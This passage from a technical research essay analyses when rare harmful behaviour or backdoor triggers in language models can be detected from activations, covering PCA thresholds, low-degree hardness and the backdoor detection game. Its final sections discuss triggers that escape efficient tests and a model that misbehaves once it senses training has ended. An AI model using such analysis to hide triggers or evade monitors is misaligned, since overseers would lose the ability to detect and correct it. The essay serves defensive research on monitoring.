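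In the idealised model, rare harmful inputs stand out individually before their direction v stands out in the covariance, so PCA is hardly needed by the time it can find v. The squared length of a noise vector in 4,096 dimensions is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of 25 adds about 640, or seven standard deviations. A detector that flags the longest activation vectors, without using v, reaches 90% detection with a 0.01% false-alarm rate at a shift of about 22. This method depends heavily on the assumption that all harmless vectors have about the same length.

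PCA does badly here because it averages over all the inputs, and 999,900 of them contribute only noise. Collecting more data of the same kind helps slowly, since the required shift is inversely proportional to the fourth root of n. Reducing it from 25 to 5 would take about 655 million inputs. Removing harmless inputs works much better. If a fast filter discarded 99% of the harmless inputs and kept all 100 harmful ones, about 10,000 inputs would remain, the rate would be about 1 in 100, and the required shift would fall from 25 to about 8. A developer who suspects that the behaviour occurs only in one kind of input, such as coding requests, should therefore run PCA on those inputs alone.

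### Can another test do better than PCA?

In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) study Gaussian data with covariance I + θvvᵀ, where v is equally likely to point in any direction. When θ is below √(d/n), no test can make the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss both approach 0, and no estimate of v keeps a meaningful overlap with it.

Weak evidence of a hidden direction remains below the threshold. For example, one can add up the variance in all directions and compare the total with d, the value expected from noise alone. At the threshold, the total exceeds d by only 0.7 standard deviations, whatever d and n are.

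The impossibility result has two exceptions that matter for a search through activations. First, if the searcher knows something about v, such as that most of its entries are zero, a test that uses this knowledge can sometimes succeed where PCA fails, though it may need much more computation. Second, the result assumes that the signal is Gaussian, and a rare shift that is absent from 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 is far from Gaussian. In the running example, √(d/n) is therefore a limit on PCA and other methods that use only the covariance matrix.

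### Many features, uneven noise and attention

A trained network has many features, and each adds variance along its own direction. A few strong features don't interfere with each other, and each produces a separate eigenvalue. Forner and colleagues study the case where the number of equally strong signals, r, is a fixed fraction of the width d. The signals' eigenvalues then spread into a band, and separating this band from the noise takes more added variance. The extra variance needed grows with the cube root of r/d, so it rises steeply at first. With 41 equal features in 4,096 dimensions (1% of the width), their formula raises the threshold on the added variance from 0.064 to about 0.086, and the required shift at a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 25 to about 29. They derived the formula with the replica method, a physics technique that involves unproven steps, and their simulations agree with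 it closely. The formula doesn't account for real features differing in strength.

The transition can also be abrupt. In the standard case, the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero at the edge like the square root of the distance, and the cosine between the estimate and v grows gradually from 0. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026) show in *Discontinuous BBP transitions* that the cosine jumps from 0 to a positive value if the density falls off faster than linearly. This can happen if some inputs are much noisier than others and only a few are close to the maximum noise level. In finite samples, an eigenvector that points partly towards v then often appears well below the theoretical threshold, but this varies strongly from sample to sample.

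At the noise levels Bocchi and colleagues simulated, their formulas give a jump only if there are more dimensions than inputs. They used five dimensions per input. The running example has 244 inputs per dimension, so it should have the ordinary, gradual transition. A jump is more likely to matter for a monitor that computes a spectrum from the few hundred tokens of one conversation.

Such a monitor also needs a rule for combining tokens. In a language model, attention combines them by computing, for each token, a weighted average of vectors from that token and earlier ones. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) works out how the choice of weights changes the BBP threshold. In its model, every token's vector is shifted by μ in one direction or the other along v, and some positions in the text tend to shift the same way. Averaging then strengthens the signal from positions with matching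 shifts and cancels the signal from positions with opposite shifts.

The only property of the weights that matters is how much they multiply the signal's variance divided by how much they multiply the noise's. For a ten-token text in which the first three tokens always shift together and the other seven shift independently, Seddik's formulas give a ratio of 1.6 with equal weights and 3 with the best possible weights, which use only the first three tokens. A simplified attention layer with no learned parameters reaches about 2.3, because early tokens enter more of its averages. Compared with equal weights, the attention layer lowers the required shift by 17%, and the best weights lower it by 27%.

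There is a second threshold that no amount of text can remove. Each word in the vocabulary has one fixed vector, so the noise in that vector is the same every time the word appears. With V words in the vocabulary, the signal-to-noise ratio after averaging must exceed d/V + √(d/V) even if the number of texts is unlimited. For d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, this is about 0.21. (Seddik describes the overlap as jumping at this threshold, but his formula has it growing from 0, as in the ordinary BBP transition.)

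These results assume that the weights are the same for every text, but in a real model, attention weights depend on the text. The results also assume that every text contains the signal, so they do not cover signals that appear in only a few texts. The supporting simulations use synthetic data. Still, averaging activations over a long response dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, much as PCA dilutes one that only a few inputs carry.

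### Using rarity instead of averaging it away

A rare, large shift shows up more clearly in the higher moments of the data than in the variance. The excess kurtosis along a direction is the fourth moment of the scores (the average of their fourth powers) after rescaling them to variance 1, minus 3, which is its value for Gaussian scores. The shift raises the variance along v by εμ² but the excess kurtosis by about εμ⁴, because large values count for more when raised to the fourth power.

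Suppose first that v is known and the shift is 5. With a million inputs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the comparison is as follows:

| Measure along v | Increase due to the harmful inputs | Standard deviation of the measure in pure noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 1.8 |
| Skewness (from the third moment) | 0.0125 | 0.0024 | 5 |
| Excess kurtosis (from the fourth moment) | 0.0625 | 0.0049 | 13 |

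The signal is barely detectable from the variance but clear from the kurtosis. If the signal is present on a fraction ε of inputs and adds variance θ, the excess kurtosis is about θ²/ε, so for a given θ, rarer signals produce more of it. The excess kurtosis shrinks as the feature becomes more common and reaches zero when the feature is present on 21% of inputs.

Kurtosis also avoids a practical problem with PCA. The variance along v is informative only if one knows what it would be without the signal. A developer who has no trusted inputs might rescale the axes using the unlabelled data, but this sets the variance to 1 in every direction, including v, so PCA can no longer detect the signal. The excess kurtosis remains after the rescaling. Independent component analysis, the best-known family of methods for finding non-Gaussian directions, usually begins with this rescaling.

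Because v is unknown, we have to search for it, and a search over all directions finds high kurtosis even in pure noise. Along the direction of any one of the million noise vectors, that vector's own score is about 64. 64⁴ divided by a million is about 17, so this single input raises the fourth moment along that direction from 3 to about 20. With a shift of 5, the fourth moment along v is only about 3.06, so a search for the largest fourth moment would return a direction that fits one random input.

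For v to beat such directions, εμ⁴ must exceed d²/n, which in the running example means a shift of more than about 20. The kurtosis search therefore needs at least about d²/(εμ⁴) inputs, while PCA needs d/(ε²μ⁴), so the kurtosis search needs fewer only if the rate ε is below 1/d. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 and d = 4,096, PCA needs about 2.4 times as many inputs. A shift of 5 would still take the kurtosis search roughly 270 million inputs, compared with 655 million for PCA.

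Finding the direction v can be difficult even with enough data. A natural method is to start from a random direction and adjust it step by step to increase the kurtosis. But a random direction overlaps with v by only about 1/64, and the signal's contribution to the kurtosis shrinks with the fourth power of the overlap. At the start, that contribution is about one 17-millionth of what it would be along v, which is almost too small to guide the search.

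A faster method weights each input by its squared length minus 4,096 and then runs PCA on the weighted data. This is also a fourth-moment method, since it multiplies a squared length by a product of two coordinates. Harmful inputs get an average weight of μ², while harmless inputs get positive and negative weights that largely cancel. By a rough calculation, using the same reasoning as for the BBP transition, the required shift in the running example is about 15, compared with 25 for ordinary PCA. At 1 in 1,000, both methods require a shift of about 8. At 1 in 100, the weighted version is worse, requiring a shift between 4 and 5 compared with 2.5 for ordinary PCA.

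These fourth-moment methods respond to anything rare. A network has many harmless sparse features, such as those for an unusual language or file format, and these also produce directions with high kurtosis. A developer would have to work out what each direction represents. Noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian would add more such directions, and harmless inputs of very different lengths would distort the weighting. A shift of 15 is also five times the shift of 3 at which counting high scores along a known v detects the signal in the same million inputs.

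## When is a signal present but too expensive to find?

In the running example, the best fast method so far finds the hidden direction v once the shift reaches about 15. If v is known, counting high scores detects the signal at a shift of about 3. Part of this difference comes from not knowing v, and no amount of computation can remove that part.

We can estimate how large that part is by imagining a search with unlimited computing time. It goes through every group of 100 inputs out of the million, adds up the activation vectors in each group, and keeps the group with the longest sum. The harmful inputs' activations are all shifted slightly towards v, so their sum is longer than that of a typical group. By a rough calculation, it becomes the longest when the shift is about 7.5, and its direction then has a cosine of about 0.76 with v. Nobody could run this search, because there are about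 10^442 such groups.

Between shifts of about 7.5 and 15, the data contain enough information to find v, but none of the fast methods described so far can extract it. Researchers call such a range a statistical-computational gap. A method is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. Nobody can prove that no fast method exists, because the proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. Researchers can instead prove that a large family of methods fails, and then argue about how much that failure implies.

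### Planted clique

The standard example of such a gap is the planted clique problem. In a graph with N vertices, a fair coin toss decides whether an edge joins each pair. Then k vertices are chosen at random and all joined to one another, forming a clique. The task is to find these k vertices.

A random graph with N vertices already contains cliques of about 2 log₂ N vertices, or about 40 when N is a million, so a planted clique stands out only if it is larger. Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that an exhaustive search can find a clique just above this size, but its running time grows like N to the power log N. The best fast algorithms need the clique to have on the order of √N vertices, which is 1,000 here. They can find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √N, but each halving of the fraction multiplies the running time by a further power of N.

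Counting edges shows where √N comes from. A random graph with a million vertices has about 250 billion edges, with a standard deviation of about 350,000. Planting a clique of k vertices adds about k²/4 edges. A clique of 1,000 vertices therefore adds about 250,000 edges, which is less than one standard deviation, but a clique of 3,000 adds about 2.25 million, which is more than six. Decades of work on cleverer methods have improved on this only by constant and logarithmic factors.

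Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard in the worst case. A method for planted clique only has to work on most random graphs, so NP-hardness does not explain the gap.

### Low-degree polynomials

If each possible edge in a graph is a variable equal to 1 or 0, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 in these variables and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. Researchers use the low-degree method to work out how high the degree must be before some polynomial can distinguish data with a planted signal from data without one.

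Let Y stand for all the data. Comparing the likelihood ratio of Y with a threshold is the most powerful test there is, but computing this ratio usually means averaging over every possible hidden signal. The low-degree advantage measures how well polynomials can do instead:

Adv(D) = the largest value, over polynomials f of degree at most D, of E_planted[f(Y)] / √E_null[f(Y)²].

Here E_planted and E_null are averages over data with and without the signal. The constant polynomial f = 1 gives a value of 1, so the advantage is always at least 1. The quantity √(Adv(D)² − 1) is the largest number of null-model standard deviations by which the signal can shift the average of a polynomial of degree at most D. A polynomial separates the two cases if the difference between its averages grows faster than its standard deviation in both cases. If √(Adv(D)² − 1) stays bounded as the data grow, no polynomial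 of degree at most D does this.

Wein points out that comparing a polynomial with a threshold might still give the right answer, even though the polynomial's average and variance do not show it. Nobody has yet ruled out this possibility for the problems discussed here.

The advantage is easy to compute if one can find polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on that are uncorrelated under the null model and have a mean square of 1. Any f is then a sum of these with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The denominator is the length of the list of coefficients, and the numerator is its dot product with the averages E_planted[hᵢ(Y)]. The ratio is largest when the coefficients are proportional to those averages, which gives

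Adv(D)² = the sum of (E_planted[hᵢ(Y)])² over all hᵢ of degree at most D.

### A worked example with Hermite polynomials

For Gaussian noise, the right polynomials are the Hermite polynomials. For a single score s along a known direction, the first four are 1, s, (s² − 1)/√2 and (s³ − 3s)/√6. The calculation for one input goes as follows:

1. If the input is harmless, every hₖ except h₀ averages 0.
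2. If the input is harmful, s has mean μ and hₖ averages μᵏ/√k!. For k = 2, for example, s² averages μ² + 1, so h₂ averages μ²/√2.
3. The input is harmful with probability ε, so the overall average of hₖ is εμᵏ/√k!.
4. Squaring and adding gives Adv(D)² = 1 + ε²(μ² + μ⁴/2! + … + μ^(2D)/D!).

Without a limit on the degree, the bracket equals e^(μ²) − 1. Multiplying over n inputs gives about exp(nε²(e^(μ²) − 1)), the same quantity that limited every test for weak anomalies along a known direction. At a shift of 3 the bracket is about 8,100. Degrees 1 and 2 contribute only 49.5 of this, so a test that uses only averages and variances misses nearly all the evidence. The largest terms have degrees 8 and 9.

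If v is unknown, one can use a formula that Wein quotes for any signal X added to independent Gaussian noise:

Adv(D)² = the sum over k from 0 to D of E[⟨X, X′⟩ᵏ]/k!.

X and X′ are two independent draws of the hidden signal, and ⟨X, X′⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. In the running example, each draw consists of a random direction and a random choice of harmful inputs. The sum of products is then μ² times the number of inputs that are harmful in both draws, times the overlap between the two directions. Two random sets of 100 inputs out of a million share 0.01 inputs on average, and two random directions overlap by about 1/64. Putting these into the formula gives:

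| Shift μ | Bound √(Adv² − 1) for degree up to 4 | Bound for degree up to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 12 |

The data consist of about four billion numbers. At a shift of 10, the signal cannot move the average of any polynomial of degree up to 14 in these numbers by more than 0.18 standard deviations. The search through groups of 100 would still find v, but it would take impossibly long. At a shift of 15, the bound no longer rules anything out, which fits the earlier estimate that a fast method works there. The value of 12 does not show that a test works, because most of it comes from the rare cases in which both draws share two or more inputs.

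### Why logarithmic degree stands in for polynomial time

The degree of 14 in the table is the natural logarithm of a million, rounded. Logarithmic degree matters because a polynomial of about that degree can approximate the output of many of the best fast methods, which, like PCA, compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data.

Suppose the eigenvalues of a d × d matrix M lie between −1 and 1 under the null model, and the signal adds one at 1 + g. For an even power p, the trace of M^p (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals the sum of the p-th powers of the eigenvalues. Noise contributes at most d and the signal contributes (1 + g)^p, so the signal dominates once p exceeds log d / log(1 + g). For d = 4,096, this threshold is 12 if the signal's eigenvalue is 2 and about 87 if it is 1.1. The trace is a polynomial whose degree is p times the degree of the matrix entries. The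 required p is proportional to log d, but the constant depends on g, so the table's limit of 14 illustrates the method but does not cover every fast algorithm at this size.

The correspondence between degree and running time is rough in both directions. A polynomial of degree log n can have about n^(log n) terms, too many to add up in polynomial time, while the determinant of a matrix has a high degree but is quick to compute. Samuel Hopkins's 2018 thesis, which turned the correspondence into a conjecture, used a slightly higher degree than log n, (log n)^(1+c) for some positive c, as a safety margin. For slower algorithms, a rule of thumb is that degree D corresponds to a running time of about n^D.

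### Directions that use few neurons

Knowing something about v can make the search cheaper. In sparse PCA, v has only k nonzero entries, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k, so the direction uses only k of the network's d neurons (the entries of the activation vector). As in ordinary PCA, the signal adds variance θ along v. Wein's survey gives a phase diagram for the case where the number of inputs is proportional to d. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it has three regions:

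- If θ is below √(k/d), recovering v is impossible.
- If θ is between √(k/d) and the smaller of 1 and k/√d, exhaustive search can recover v, but nobody knows a fast method.
- If θ is larger than that, fast methods work.

For d = 4,096 and about as many inputs, this gives:

| Neurons used by v | Impossible for θ below | Fast methods for θ above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1 |
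| 256 | 0.25 | 1 |

The value of 1 is the BBP threshold, above which ordinary PCA works without using sparsity. So sparsity helps fast methods only if v uses fewer than about √d neurons, which is 64 here. In the hard region, the running time of the best known algorithms rises smoothly with k, at about exp(k²/d). Polynomials of degree well below k²/d provably fail, so the low-degree prediction matches the known running times. The exponent k²/d is 16 for 256 neurons and 256 for 1,024 neurons.

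A signal is easiest to find when its direction is a single neuron, because a developer could then examine the neurons one at a time, all 4,096 of them in the running example. Reporting a signal when any neuron has at least five scores above 5 gives a false alarm in about 5% of pure-noise samples and detects a shift of 3.5 about 82% of the time. When the direction is spread over all the neurons, the fast methods need a shift about four times as large.

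### Features that appear on few inputs

A feature that uses all 4,096 neurons can still be sparse in another sense if it appears on very few inputs, like the rare behaviour in the running example. Mao and Wein (2021) study a problem of this type in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*.

Write the activation vectors as the rows of a table with n rows and d columns. Adding up the columns with the entries of v as weights gives the list of all n scores along v. In Mao and Wein's model, this list consists mostly of zeros, while weights at right angles to v give pure Gaussian noise. Finding v therefore amounts to finding the sparsest list that weighted sums of the columns can produce. Mao and Wein prove that a fast method succeeds if d is much smaller than n and

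dε is much smaller than √n.

They also prove that all low-degree polynomials fail if dε is much larger than √n. The fast method is essentially the length-weighted PCA described earlier, a slight variant of an algorithm that Hopkins, Schramm, Shi and Steurer proposed in 2016. In the running example, dε is 0.41 and √n is 1,000, so dε is below the fast method's limit by a factor of more than 2,000. Ignoring logarithmic factors, dε would reach that limit only if the feature were present on about a quarter of all inputs or more.

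This seems to contradict the estimate that the same method needs a shift of about 15. The results differ because the model has no noise along v. Harmless inputs score exactly 0, so the harmful scores must be large enough to bring the variance along v up to 1, as in every other direction. If 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful, a typical harmful score is about 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in the other directions.

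The lack of noise along v in harmless inputs is enough to find v. A random sample of 4,096 inputs has about a 66% chance of containing no harmful ones. If it contains none, all the inputs lie exactly in the 4,095-dimensional subspace perpendicular to v, and solving a system of linear equations finds v. This method fails if harmless inputs vary along v as much as along other directions, as one would expect in a real network.

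Mao and Wein's method can handle such noise, because their theorem covers any fixed list of scores, with or without exact zeros. The fourth moment of the scores, which is about 3 + εμ⁴, must then be well above d/√n. In the running example d/√n is 4.1, and εμ⁴ reaches that value at a shift of about 14, which agrees with the earlier estimate and with the table of low-degree bounds. Meeting the condition on dε therefore does not show that a feature is strong enough to be found in noisy activations.

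### Detection without recovery

A method that recovers v usually also solves detection, because a developer can estimate v from half of the inputs, score the other half along it, and check for an excess of high scores. But detection can be easier than recovery. The two tasks appear to become easy at the same clique size in planted clique, but not in a variant Wein describes called planted dense subgraph, where the hidden vertices have more edges among themselves than usual without forming a complete clique. In some cases, counting all the edges in the graph reveals that a dense part exists, but finding that part is much harder.

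Sohn and Wein (2025), in *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials*, find the exact point at which low-degree polynomials begin to recover the hidden structure in a similar problem. A symmetric N × N table of noisy numbers contains a hidden block, formed by a fraction ρ of the rows and the matching columns, in which every entry is higher by λ on average. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, a block with λ = 0.042 raises the sum of all the entries by three standard deviations, which is enough to reveal its presence. A known fast algorithm finds nearly all the block's rows once λ is above 1/(ρ√(eN)), about 0.061 here. Sohn and Wein prove that, below that value, polynomials of degree up to order 1/λ² are hardly better at predicting whether a given row belongs to the block than always guessing the average. The best known algorithms in this range take time of about exp(1/λ²),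 an exponent of around 400 at λ = 0.05.

Recovery is harder than detection partly because a random guess is much less likely to succeed. A coin toss answers a detection problem correctly half the time, but a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has less than a 1 in 10^250 chance of having a cosine of at least 0.5 with v. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Zhangsong Li, 2026) uses this difference to predict where recovery becomes hard. A fast recovery method could be turned into a fast test that succeeds on planted data far more often than it raises a false alarm on noise. Even a loose bound on the low-degree advantage is enough to rule out such a test. This argument is simpler than Sohn and Wein's and applies to more models, but it assumes that the low-degree prediction is correct for a related detection problem. Their result about polynomials doesn't need that assumption.

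A developer auditing a language model could therefore learn with little computation that a set of a million inputs contains something unusual, without having enough computing power to find its direction in the activations or the inputs responsible.

### Is the low-degree prediction reliable?

Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c), then no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the signal. The conjecture applies only when the entries of the data are independent under the null model, the planted distribution stays the same when the underlying objects (such as the vertices of a graph) are relabelled, and the signal survives when fresh noise replaces a small constant fraction of the entries.

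The main evidence for the conjecture is that, in dozens of problems, low-degree polynomials fail in the same range as all known fast algorithms. Wein lists these problems, which include planted clique, sparse PCA, community detection and group testing. For many of them, researchers have also proved that such polynomials succeed where fast algorithms do, but some proofs are missing. When Wein wrote, for example, nobody had written out a proof that polynomials of logarithmic degree succeed in sparse PCA above the BBP threshold.

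The oldest exceptions use exact algebra. One example has 10,000 unknown bits and a list of equations, each giving the sum of three bits modulo 2. Low-degree polynomials need about a million equations to tell whether the sums are random or come from a real assignment of bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, needs only somewhat more than 10,000. But it fails if a small fraction of the sums are wrong, and researchers believe that no fast method can then solve the problem with fewer than about a million equations.

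Lattice reduction, which finds short whole-number combinations of vectors, has a similar weakness. If every input's score along v is exactly +1 or −1, low-degree methods need far more than d² inputs (d² is about 17 million for d = 4,096), while a method based on the Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász algorithm needs only 4,097. Mao and Wein explain that this method works only when the scores are discrete or extremely close to discrete, so it can't be used on noisy activations.

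Hopkins's noise condition excludes both exceptions, but the conjecture is still false. In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020), Holmgren and Wein refuted the original version by exploiting the type of noise it allowed, proposed a different type, and showed that the symmetry condition was also necessary. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025), Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari gave a counterexample that satisfies all the conditions. They hid the values of a polynomial over a finite field in the data and detected them with a decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes. The low-degree advantage suggests that detection takes nearly exponential time, but their algorithm takes only about N^(log N) time, where N is the number of vertices in the graph that carries the signal.

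That is still slower than polynomial time. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, closed the remaining gap (this is Songtao Mao, not the Cheng Mao of the planted-vector paper). He gives each vertex of a graph a hidden string of bits and computes each edge from the strings of its two endpoints. Any small set of edges then behaves exactly like independent coin tosses, so no low-degree polynomial has any advantage at all. The graph as a whole, however, has a simple algebraic structure, which the following test exposes:

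1. Choose a few reference vertices, in proportion to log N, and about √N other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, list its edges to the reference vertices as zeros and ones.
3. Extend each list with the products of its entries, up to a certain number of factors.
4. Check whether the extended lists are linearly independent in arithmetic modulo 2.

The products are almost always independent in a random graph, but they are dependent in the planted graph because they all come from a small family of functions. The test still works at a low rate of noise because each original list is so short that many lists contain no changed entry, and these are enough to create the dependence. The test takes about as long as reading the graph once.

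Researchers have begun to prove what does follow when low-degree tests fail. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a result by Hsieh, Kane and colleagues for strings of bits whose distribution does not depend on their order. If the low-degree advantage vanishes at logarithmic degree, no test can detect the signal once a little noise is added, however long the test runs. Chen and Li prove the same for graphs hidden in a random background where each vertex has at most one neighbour on average. For denser backgrounds, their proof requires the hidden graph to be close to a tree, and they give an example showing that some such restriction is necessary.

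These theorems do not cover a rare shift along an unknown direction in Gaussian noise. For that problem, the prediction still rests on its record with similar problems, which is fairly good evidence. Some noise-tolerant counterexamples have null models whose entries are not independent, unlike the idealised Gaussian noise here. In one that Wein describes, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix reveals a signal that low-degree polynomials miss. The noise-tolerant counterexamples that also meet Hopkins's other conditions use error-correcting codes chosen to defeat low-degree tests, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a structure. Someone hiding a signal on purpose could use one, and could also use cryptography.

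### From random data to one trained network

Even if the prediction is correct, it would mean only that no fast method works on most random draws of v and the harmful inputs as the problem grows. A developer has one network of fixed size. Wein notes that if the location of a planted clique were fixed in advance, a trivial algorithm could have the answer built in. The same applies to a fixed v, so this kind of hardness is not a property of a single network.

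Wein also suggests that if an idealised problem is hard, the real one is probably harder still. This is plausible for a developer who has only a table of activations, because real noise is messier than Gaussian noise. When the noise is very heavy-tailed, however, the failure of polynomials is weaker evidence of hardness, since extreme values can make them fail while other fast methods still work. A developer who has the network itself also knows more than the idealised searcher. Later layers may use the feature, so the weights may contain information about v. Training may also have concentrated v on a few neurons, which would make the search require far less computation. The developer can also run the network on new inputs chosen to make the behaviour more common.

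Labels help even more, because they remove the need to search through 10^442 groups of inputs. At a shift of 7.5, a developer who knew which 100 inputs were harmful could average their activation vectors to get a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 to v.

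## Can a hidden trigger escape every efficient test?

The signals in the previous sections were hidden by chance, but someone who tampers with a model can choose a signal that is hard to find. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only on rare inputs, called trigger inputs, while it behaves normally on all others. The trigger may be a fixed word, a style of writing or any other property of the input the model can compute. In the running example, the 100 harmful inputs would be the trigger inputs.

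Calling a backdoor undetectable can mean three different things:

- Nobody can find the trigger in advance, by testing the model or studying its weights.
- Nobody can flag a trigger input when it arrives.
- The harmful behaviour leaves no readable trace in the activations, even while it is happening.

A trigger that nobody can find in advance may still be easy to flag on arrival.

### Finding the trigger in advance

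A developer who sees only the model's outputs can find a trigger input only by luck, and choosing the inputs cleverly may not help. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers triggers scattered so evenly that earlier outputs don't help a tester choose the next query. The chance that m queries include a trigger is at most mε, so in the running example 1,000 queries have at most a 10% chance. This is a worst case, because many real triggers follow a pattern that a tester might guess.

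The trigger may also appear at different rates in tests and in real use. If the trigger is a sign that the model is no longer being tested, it could appear in 1 in 10,000 test inputs and in nearly every real conversation. Passing the test would then be little evidence that the model behaves well in real use.

When the evaluator can read the activations, Srivastava's formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the risk depends on how good the probe is, and no longer on how rare the trigger was in tests. But the formula assumes that a working probe exists and that the evaluator can sample real use.

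### The detection game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can flag a trigger input on arrival. They study functions that answer 0 or 1, and define a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. The trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
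3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender says which of the two it is.

The defender has a complete description of the function it received. For a neural network, this would include the weights, from which the defender could compute every activation. The defender can also run the function on random inputs, but cannot compare it with the original. A defender who guesses at random is right half the time.

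The trigger is random because the game would otherwise be trivial. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so the defender could not tell which had the backdoor. The attacker must also choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could start from a function with a backdoor and remove it, which would look the same to the defender as inserting one.

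### A defender with unlimited time

How often the defender can win depends on ε and on the flexibility of the function class, measured by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold" have VC dimension 1. The threshold can be set to flag or not flag any single input, but if two inputs have different scores, no threshold flags only the lower-scoring one. Linear classifiers on activation vectors of width d have VC dimension d + 1, or 4,097 in the running example. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper.

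Writing VC for this number, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can win with probability at least 1 − 15·VC·ε, and that the attacker can hold any defender to 1 − (VC − 1)ε/2. Neither figure falls below one half. At ε = 1 in 10,000 this gives:

| VC dimension | Defender can guarantee | Attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 99.96% |
| 100 | 85% | 99.5% |
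| 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 4,097 | 50% | 80% |
| 10,001 or more | 50% | 50% |

The defender's method shows why the product of VC and ε matters. In the running example, the defender runs the suspect function on 2,000 random inputs, trains a new function on the outputs, and uses it to predict the output on the suspect input. A sample this small has at least an 82% chance of missing every input on which the original and backdoored functions differ, so the new function usually imitates the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. But the sample must also be large enough to learn from. The best learner's error rate is at most about VC/2,000. This bound is 0.5% for a VC dimension of 10, but for 4,097 it exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

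In this game, rarer triggers are easier to detect, because a low ε restricts what the attacker can change. Unlike a real monitor, the defender also faces a trigger half the time. The proof guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 10·VC·ε, where VC is the VC dimension. If a fraction ε of real inputs are triggers, false alarms could therefore outnumber triggers by 10·VC to 1. For a VC dimension of 10, the guaranteed precision is about 1%, however rare the trigger is.

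For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula guarantees a 99% win rate only if ε is below about 1 in 12 trillion. The guarantee covers the worst case over all input distributions and functions, and according to the companion post, the VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. A defence based on learning would do better wherever learning works better than the bounds suggest.

### Efficient detection and efficient learning

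The method above takes exponential time because it uses an optimal but slow learner. A faster learner can replace it if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that agrees with the true function on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that for every such class, a polynomial-time defender can win with high confidence if ε is small enough.

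Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks the bits of an input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect a trigger just by running the tree once on the suspect input and counting the checks.

To see why, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree. The trees then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these make up at least 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs. At ε = 1 in 10,000, j + k must be at least 14, so at least one leaf is at depth 7 or deeper. In a tree with ten leaves, at most 8% of random inputs get that deep. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 7 has a false-alarm rate of at most 8% and misses at most 8% of triggers.

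The results for different classes are as follows, where "small" means that the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length:

| Functions | Efficient learning from random examples | Efficient detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | Yes |
| Small decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Unknown | Yes, by running the tree once |
| Small Boolean formulas | No, under a cryptographic assumption | Unknown |
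| Small Boolean circuits | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

A Boolean circuit, unlike a formula, can reuse intermediate results. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so the last row is the important one. Under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden triggers escape every efficient test, including tests that can inspect the whole model.

This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precisely hidden. According to the companion post, trained networks are still hard to understand in a looser sense. The post also notes that a developer can observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues analyse, access to the attacker's secret key would make detection easy.

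Counting questions in a decision tree is called a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function computed its answer. A monitor that reads activations works similarly. Such defences can fail if they look at one component at a time. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. When the formula is run on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of its input values at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. To detect it, a monitor would have to consider combinations of gates or first rewrite the formula.

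The motivating case is a model that behaves well in training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. This trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, so it is not drawn at random. The relearning defence may not help, because training a fresh copy could reproduce the bad behaviour.

### Which triggers can training install?

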